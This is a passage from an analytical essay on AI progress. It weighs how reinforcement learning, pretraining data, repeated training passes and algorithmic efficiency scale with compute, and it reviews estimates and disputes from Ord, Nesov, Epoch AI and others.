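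His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. When o1 used 100 times more inference compute, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more compute. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, shows the same pattern, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

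Ord then makes a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that matching the gain from 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching one GPT step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. On these estimates, four years of growth at 10% a month yields about one GPT-sized step if the compute goes into pretraining and a third of a step if it goes into reinforcement learning.

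Reinforcement learning nevertheless produced large gains in 2024 and 2025, which Ord attributes to its starting as a tiny share of training compute, so that multiplying it added little to the total. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute and the total grows 10% a month, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes less than one month's growth. The next tenfold increase brings it level with pretraining and takes about six months' growth, and the one after that takes 18 months. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached equal compute for reinforcement learning and pretraining by July 2025. Reinforcement learning can grow from a tiny share only once, so projecting the pace of those years forward partly extrapolates a one-time gain.

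Reinforcement learning may need more chip time than pretraining for the same number of FLOP, because it uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that reinforcement learning reaches 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining.

Ord also attributes most of the improvement from reinforcement learning to the longer reasoning it makes possible. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compares an Anthropic model with a reasoning model probably derived from it. On difficult mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher at the same length of reasoning, and another 28 points higher when it reasoned up to 30 times longer. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every run.

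### Objections to Ord's estimates

The 10,000-fold figure is based on slopes read from a few points in one company's charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also notes that the slope depends on the training method. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently when it was a small part of the total, so later models may have been trained more efficiently than o1 and o3. This uncertainty about the slope seems a serious weakness in the estimate, because doubling the slope would remove the difference Ord found between reinforcement learning and inference.

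The cost of long reasoning also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of any fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This decline makes it cheaper to match last year's best performance but doesn't reduce the cost of this year's best, so Ord's point about cost still applies at the frontier.

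In the online discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first version of Ord's essay, one reader objected that reinforcement learning raises the ceiling on what inference can achieve, because a model without it might never solve some problems, however long it reasoned. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that somebody must still pay for that reasoning. How much this cost matters depends on the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing an AI system's cost with the cost of a person doing the same work. If a system uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, it is no less competitive with the person than it was on the shorter job.

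Comparing training methods by how much information they provide has a similar limit. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn only whether a long answer was right, while in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. But a reader of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* suggested that much of what pretraining teaches may be useless, while developers aim reinforcement learning at skills they want.

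### Nesov's reply, and what happened in 2026

Ord made a stronger claim about pretraining, writing in 2025 that its growth had "stalled out". Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, disagrees. He thinks returns were always close to logarithmic and people expected too much from too little compute. On a scale where each full step takes 100 times more compute, GPT-4.5's tenfold increase over GPT-4 was half a step, so people should have expected only a modest improvement.

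*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of notes, also argues that leading models stayed small because companies lacked the hardware to offer very large ones to many users. Doing so requires enough systems of closely linked chips with enough memory to hold the model, and these systems were scarce until recently. If this shortage, rather than poor returns, caused the pause in model growth, the pause would end when the equipment arrived.

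Ord's answer narrows the disagreement by accepting that the scaling laws may still hold. He says his concern is that companies were increasing pretraining compute more slowly and getting less practical value from each tenfold increase. One possible reason for the lower value is that models had already learned from nearly all books, leaving poorer text for later runs. Nesov wrote in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that reasoning training might mostly draw out abilities a model already had from pretraining, which is close to Ord's view.

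Events since then support Nesov's view that pretraining had not stalled. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the first GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from later training alone. OpenAI then fixed its pretraining problems and resumed pretraining. Nesov infers that GPT-5.5 has a new, larger base model, partly because its price doubled and its training data is more recent. He estimates that the largest models grew about tenfold between September 2025 and September 2026, to 10–20 trillion parameters, and that leading models of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be 50 times GPT-4's training compute, enough to halve the reducible error under the corrected fit. These are an outsider's inferences, but models would not have reached that size if pretraining had stalled.

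Reinforcement learning also kept improving models after Ord wrote. According to Nesov, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 very likely share a base model, yet GPT-5.4 is notably stronger. Ord predicted "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before the cheap increases ran out, so gains during 2026 don't refute him. A better test will come once reinforcement learning takes up at least half of the training budget at every leading company and can grow only as fast as the budget.

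Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how much each kind of training contributed to the gains of 2026, because both grew at once and the companies don't publish compute figures for either. If returns stay logarithmic, as Nesov expects, 10% monthly growth in compute only keeps capabilities improving at a constant speed, and progress would slow if compute grew more slowly.

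## What do more data and more passes over it add?

More compute brings the full improvement predicted by the scaling law only if training data grows too. A developer who keeps model size and data in balance multiplies each by roughly the square root of the increase in compute. At 10% a month, compute grows 97-fold in four years, so the developer would need about ten times as many tokens.

Under the corrected fit, too little data causes about 49% of a balanced model's reducible error, and enlarging the model doesn't reduce that part. If the text ran out and the developer put all the new compute into a larger model, 59% of the reducible error would remain after four years, compared with 44% under balanced growth. No model, however large, could get below 49%, which balanced growth reaches in three and a half years.

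### Ten times today's text

Alibaba disclosed a training set of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 in 2025, and Meta disclosed 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Ten times as much data would be 360–400 trillion tokens.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open training sets, contains 130 trillion tokens, Google's index 510 trillion and the whole web 3,100 trillion. Papers on data shortage still cite these figures in 2026, although the range for the index is wide, from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They also assume that only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and that repeated passes can stretch that portion up to fivefold. With both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens, almost exactly what four years of growth would require.

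At 20 tokens per parameter, that stock supports a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If leading models used 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, as Nesov estimates, training runs growing 10% a month would reach that limit in early 2030. New writing won't delay that date much if the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year, as Villalobos and colleagues expect. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, but there is little research on whether training on them improves models' language skills.

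### Why sparse models may need more

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. A component called a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts, and the model doesn't use the rest for that token. Only the parameters used for a token, called active parameters, count towards training compute, so a developer can make the whole model much larger with little extra compute per token.

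Sparser models save compute but need more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that the sparser the model, the fewer active parameters it should have for a given compute budget. If each token then takes less arithmetic, the same budget has to cover more tokens. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that a model with one expert in eight active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and that a model with one in 32 active needs about six times as many. He starts from 40 tokens per parameter, the best ratio Meta measured for its dense Llama 3 model, instead of the older rule of 20.

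With *r* tokens per active parameter, a run of C operations needs √(rC/6) tokens:

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed at 10²⁷ FLOP | After four years at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, older rule | 20 | 58 trillion | 570 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 82 trillion | 800 trillion |
| One expert in 8 active | 120 | 140 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| One expert in 32 active | 240 | 200 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

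On the last row, a run in 2026 would already need five times as much text as Meta disclosed. Sparsity makes text run short sooner, but a developer without enough can still train a less sparse model, or use more active parameters than the optimum, at some loss of efficiency.

### What a repeated pass is worth

Developers have long repeated their best text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than one pass over its web crawl. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what such repetition was worth across 400 training runs. Up to four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but with many more, the value of adding compute fell to zero. Their formula replaces the token count in the scaling law with an effective count:

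D′ = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that controls how quickly repeats lose value. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to new runs and got an R* of 4.4 for dense models. With that value, four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.2 times as much unique data, and sixteen passes to one over 5.3 times as much. More passes can't raise the multiple above 5.4.

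In this formula an extra pass can become useless but never harmful, whereas real models eventually memorise the text and get worse at predicting anything else. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts repeated tokens as new ones but adds a penalty, which in its simplest form is P × R × N/U. The penalty rises with the number of extra passes (R) and with the size of the model relative to its unique data (N/U). The researchers tested their law by training the models that it and rival laws predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the original scaling law's choice was 700 million parameters and ten passes, while the new law's was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model was clearly better at predicting new text.

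*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. This is about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 240.

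They also found that a fixed amount of text limits how much compute is useful. Their fitted model predicts the best result at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes with 0.5 billion unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes with 1 billion. Beyond those points, more compute makes the model worse, however the developer divides it between size and passes. The two runs use about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ and 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the useful compute, the same square-root relation as before. These models were very small and trained with a single recipe, and better recipes move the limit.

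Sparse models seem to tolerate repeated data less well. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that small dense models could train on the same data for eight passes with little damage, while mixtures of experts with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four. By 32 passes, the mixtures performed worse than the dense models. The damage rose with total parameters, including inactive ones. If this holds in large models, repeating data will do less to relieve the shortage Nesov describes, because the models that need the most text also benefit least from reusing it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, let the mixtures beat dense models even at 64 passes, though no method fully matched training on new text.

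Wu and colleagues found the opposite for another kind of sparsity, in which the individual parameters in use keep changing during training. At 50% sparsity, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9, so repeated text stayed useful for longer. Few leading developers are known to train this way, so the result matters more as a possible way to make better use of repeated text than as a description of current models.

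### Spending compute to save data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the models worse. Much stronger weight decay, which continually pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, fixed this. The best value was about 30 times the usual one. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped more than training one very large model.

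The combination would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data if compute were unlimited, according to an extrapolation. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less. Under the 20-token rule, that much text would call for a single model of 10 million parameters, so the method uses enormously more compute for a moderate saving in data. Running the result need not take as much compute, because a single small model trained on the output of an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

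The main doubt is whether the gain would hold at a much larger scale. The largest data set in these pretraining experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, and the ones Alibaba and Meta disclosed are more than 20,000 times larger. The gain held steady as data grew from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, which is encouraging, but that range is narrow for such a long extrapolation. The team also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens slightly outperformed one trained by the usual method on 73 billion.

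### Filtering and synthetic text

Filtering improves the average quality of text but discards most of it. One widely used web collection keeps only 2.4% of a raw pool of 280 trillion tokens, or about 7 trillion. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered text worked better than 32 passes over the strictly filtered version. They expect a milder filter with fewer passes to work better than either. Heavy filtering makes less sense as compute grows, because a larger run needs more text than a strict filter leaves.

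Developers can also add material by generating synthetic text. In a second Stanford study, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Mixing the rewrites with the originals had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much real data, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 versions. Adding generated explanations between parts of each document, to make one very long document, raised that multiple to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off.

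Some of that gain may come from the data used to train Llama 3.1 8B, the model that wrote the text. It is far larger than the 300-million-parameter models being trained and had already learned from vastly more text. Frontier developers don't have a much better model to use in this way. The team thinks the method would also work for a model rewriting its own training data, but didn't test this by training a generator from scratch.

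A gain in data efficiency can be converted into time. If a method makes each token worth *m* times as much, it covers an *m*²-fold rise in compute, which takes 2 ln *m* / ln 1.1 months at 10% a month:

| Method | Gain in effective data | Growth it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on partly masked text | 1.3× | 6 months |
| Rewritten documents | 1.48× | 8 months |
| Documents with added explanations | 1.80× | 12 months |
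| Five and a half passes | 3.3× | 25 months |
| Strong weight decay and five-model ensemble | 3.75× | 28 months |

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the first figure, and the figure for repeated passes follows from Chai and Xiong's formula. The gains overlap because the ensemble's baseline already repeats its data, so multiplying them all together would exaggerate the total. A developer can make each gain only once, and even the largest postpones the shortage by a little over two years.

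### Tasks that check their own answers

Reinforcement learning depends much less on the stock of text, because the model trains on its own attempts at tasks. More compute allows more attempts, so compute can create training data. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train the network.

Nesov suspected that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has, partly because of a study that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. However, the study covered short training runs with public methods, and the gains from reinforcement learning since then make it a poor guide to what the leading companies can do.

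*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when models are fine-tuned on long written-out reasoning, several passes over a few examples work better than one pass over many, for the same number of training steps. The limit on repetition in pretraining therefore doesn't directly apply to later training.

The scarce resource is instead the tasks. Someone has to build each environment, such as a working copy of a shopping website, and a reliable way to score what the model does there. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. More spending and help from AI can increase the number of environments, but faster chips alone don't. Work whose quality is hard to check, such as running a company, may have no good automatic score.

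### Millidge's argument

Better training data may already have contributed more to AI progress than forecasters recognize. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters credit algorithms with whatever progress compute can't explain, although much of it comes from better data. His main example is Qwen 3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen 3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are close to what benchmarks test. Qwen 3 also used more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, and Millidge says he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence. To test the claim, he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with compute held fixed.

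*pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a similar experiment. It paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

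This supports Millidge for small models. GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute, and at that scale the balance could be quite different. Large models have room for mediocre text that would crowd out something useful in a small one, and many design improvements matter because they make large runs possible. Ho accepts that data explains much of the progress, partly because models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, but doubts that it explains all of it.

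Most of the data sets in the experiment were also different selections from Common Crawl. Better selection got more out of the same stock of data, but it can't keep doing so indefinitely. If Millidge is right, some of the progress that forecasters extrapolate as a steady stream of new algorithms comes from using up a finite resource.

### A second engine or a condition?

In pretraining, more compute keeps improving models only if the amount of data grows too. The gains calculated from the scaling law already assume ten times the tokens after four years, so treating more data as a further boost would count it twice. When new text is scarce, repeated passes over existing text can help make up the shortfall, and at best they work almost as well as new text.

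Better data adds something that compute growth alone does not, but the usual measures of algorithmic progress already include it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of good data among the possible bottlenecks on AI progress, but also cites the opposing view that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If that view is right, better methods would ease the shortage as they arrive. The small-scale results on weight decay and ensembles show that such methods exist, but not that they will arrive fast enough to increase effective data by about 77% a year, as 10% monthly compute growth requires.

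Reinforcement learning comes closest to being a second source of improvement, because a model with more compute can generate more of its own training data. This works only where developers have built enough tasks with reliable scores, so the effect is likely to be strongest in programming and mathematics and much weaker in work that can't be graded automatically.

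## How does compute feed better algorithms?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how many times less training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of capability at a later date. If one developer needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2024 and another needed 2.5 × 10²³ two years later, the required compute fell fourfold, or by half each year. If it fell threefold each year instead, it would halve about every seven and a half months.

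### Catching up and moving ahead

Some estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which can be calculated from release dates, test scores and compute figures. It is harder to measure how much further the best developer can get with the same compute, because researchers must compare real training runs with ones that never happened, such as a run that matches today's best model using 2023 methods. They estimate the results of those runs by extrapolating from scaling laws. The argument about AI's pace depends mainly on this second kind of progress, at the frontier.

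Catching up tends to be faster, because later developers can learn from earlier models. In distillation, a small model trains on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and it wouldn't help a developer who already has the best model.

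Rates calculated over short intervals can also be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of more than 200-million-fold in a year.

### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a formula relating prediction error to model size, data and date, using over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compute efficiency therefore grew 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. A later calculation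 with updated data gave a wider interval for the yearly gain, from 1.5 to 64 times.

The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can misattribute the effect of one to the other. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that this could have made his estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

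Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They combined scores from 38 tests into one capability score, *K*, by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related it to training compute, C:

K = k ln C + b

Here *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve models. Using *k* from the Llama 2 family alone would give a factor of 4, and using *k* from Llama 3.1 would give a factor of 20.

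In 2025, Aaron Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. For each of several levels, he fitted a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was nearly 60-fold. One level implied a 30,000-fold yearly fall, which shows how badly a few unusual models can distort such a trend.

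| What the estimate covers | Method | Factor per year | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models retrained with public methods and data, 2019–2025 | Experiment | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Statistical fit | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Length of tasks that models can complete | Statistical fit | 3 | 2–40 |
| Combined score from many tests | Statistical fit | 6 | 1–50 |
| Catching up with recent models, 2023–2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 (median) | 2–200 |

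The ranges don't all cover the same kinds of uncertainty. The first covers only the noise in the small-scale experiments from *pretraining progress is mostly data*, while the last is Scher's 80% interval around an overall guess of 20.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while Scher's figure includes gains from later training and from distillation. By one estimate Ho collected, reasoning training alone improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Newer models may also do well on tests because developers trained them for similar questions. Ho's own guess, which covers all stages of training, is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

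Ho is somewhat reassured that different methods all suggest gains of several times a year. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three often-quoted figures measure different things: the 2024 study's halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of 4 times a year, and a threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models. Their apparent agreement is therefore weak evidence for any of them.

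The essay also checks the rate against GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of tests for $73. The essay gives a rough guess at the factors behind this 600-fold fall in cost: 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is about 1.9 times a year, well below most of the estimates for recent models.

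Estimates of how much algorithms contributed to frontier progress differ just as widely. Tadepalli uses a decomposition that attributes 46% of the growth in task length to algorithms and the rest to compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient while training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, so the shared methods account for less than a fifth of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. But developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for the same capability, so much of the gain from better methods may be specific to individual companies.

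### Where the gains came from

The 2024 study implies that methods improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible by retraining old and new designs side by side (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

They first took a small, modern language model and replaced one component at a time with an older version, including the way the model tracks word order, the method for adjusting parameters and the schedule for the size of those adjustments. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of these improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped, since the separate gains, including the change of basic design described next, multiply to 21.7, but the model that combined them was only 7.9 times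 as efficient as the old one.

The researchers then tested whether gains change with scale. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a limited memory of what came before. Almost all current models are Transformers, which can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The team trained both designs at many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers, and fitted a curve to each:

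- LSTM: reducible error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: reducible error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage increases with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which required more compute for both designs. The exponents imply that the advantage grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

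By contrast, a Transformer with its post-2017 improvements removed had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089. Those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. The correction makes little difference in small runs, but in large ones its benefit grows roughly as the square root of compute.

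Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the gains are:

| Source | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two sources account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

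So the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. A series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixtures of experts would seem to become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient over time compared with ordinary Transformers, because the study credits mixtures of experts with a constant twofold gain.

The extrapolation is the study's main weakness. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, some 100,000 times less than the scale in the table. If the gap between the two exponents changes by 25% either way, with the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 times, or from 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over eleven years. The two scale-dependent changes still supply most of the gain at either extreme. Far less had also been published on tuning large LSTMs than on tuning Transformers, and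 better settings might narrow the gap between them. The study includes no experiments on data and covers methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

### Counting the same gain twice

Over four years of 10% monthly growth, training compute rises 97-fold. A threefold yearly gain from algorithms contributes another factor of 81, so effective compute rises about 7,900-fold. If the yearly gain from algorithms is instead 1.57-fold, as found in small experiments, effective compute rises about 590-fold. If it is tenfold, as Ho guesses, effective compute rises nearly a million-fold.

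This multiplication goes wrong when part of the measured algorithmic gain came from growing compute. If nobody improves on the Transformer for four years while training compute grows 97-fold, the fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by a further factor of 5.9. A researcher who compares the new models with LSTMs will report algorithmic progress of 56% a year, even though the algorithms have not changed. Effective compute, measured as the amount an LSTM would have needed, rises by a factor of 97 × 5.9, or 572.

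That figure is correct as a statement about LSTMs. The mistake is to put it into the Transformer's own scaling law, whose steeper slope already includes the advantage:

| Growth in compute used | Scaling law applied | Reducible error left |
|---|---|---|
| 97× (actual) | Transformer | 65% |
| 572× (LSTM equivalent) | LSTM | 65% |
| 572× (LSTM equivalent) | Transformer | 55% |

The first two calculations agree, and the third counts the same gain twice. The exponents come from tiny models, so the percentages are not forecasts, but the double counting would occur at any scale where one design improves faster than the other.

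Gains in chip utilisation can lead to the same mistake in a more ordinary way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the hypothetical example of a company whose utilisation drops from 60% to 40% when it connects more chips, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times faster, and the company might reasonably call that algorithmic progress. But training compute already includes utilisation, so a forecaster who multiplies compute growth by algorithmic progress counts the engineers' work twice. The essay suggests that Amodei's figure of 4 times a year includes some gains of this kind.

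### If compute stopped growing

Double counting matters most in forecasts where compute growth slows. A forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as a separate threefold yearly gain will expect it to continue after training runs stop growing. If much of that gain came from using the same methods at larger scales, that part would stop too.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how large that part has been, using figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. As compute grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Without another change of that size, progress at fixed compute would be much slower still.

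The true dependence on scale could be stronger. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies cited by Forethought found larger gains that grow with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Reinforcement learning probably needs scale too, because training can't reinforce success at a task if the model never succeeds. Nobody has yet measured how its benefit changes with compute the way researchers have for pretraining.

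There are also reasons to expect progress to continue. Better data can raise capability without a larger training run, and some data improvements, such as strict filtering, work best at small scale. Forethought adds that a freeze at a very large scale might leave more room for progress than the historical figures suggest, because methods that are useless in runs of 10²⁷ FLOP could become worthwhile at 10³², and researchers would only have begun to look for them. That is possible, but there is no evidence yet of how many such methods exist, and the historical record better supports the expectation that a freeze would slow algorithmic progress substantially.

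### Testing new methods takes compute

Compute also affects algorithmic progress through research, because how well a method works can depend on scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that it is common for a method to work in a small model and fail in a large one. Other methods work only in larger models. Training GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time. The mistaken 2020 advice on balancing model size and training data lasted two years partly because it did little harm in small runs.

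More compute does not necessarily mean more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the number of experiments near frontier scale as:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute of a frontier model

The factor *x* is how much smaller than the final run an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. If experiments at a thousandth of the final scale are good enough, and a company has as much compute for research as for its final run, it can do 1,000 of them. If both amounts then grow 10% a month, it can still do only 1,000, because each experiment has to grow with the final run. If experiments can instead stay the same size, the company can do about three times as many each year. Growth in compute therefore speeds up research only to the extent that small experiments remain informative as the final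 run grows.

Better researchers might get more out of each experiment by choosing more promising ideas or by learning to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. Whether AI systems could speed up AI research by themselves also depends on how far skill can replace compute in this way. Cunningham and colleagues treat a lack of compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck separate from a lack of compute for running AI researchers or for final training runs.

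Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this substitution from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two can replace each other, companies should have moved strongly towards compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

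Compute and researchers are good substitutes if σ is above 1, and useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, if σ is 0. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if the relative price of compute halved, a company would use six times as much of it per employee.

The answer reversed under the assumption that research needs experiments near frontier scale. Compute became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. The estimate of σ under this assumption was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no further progress.

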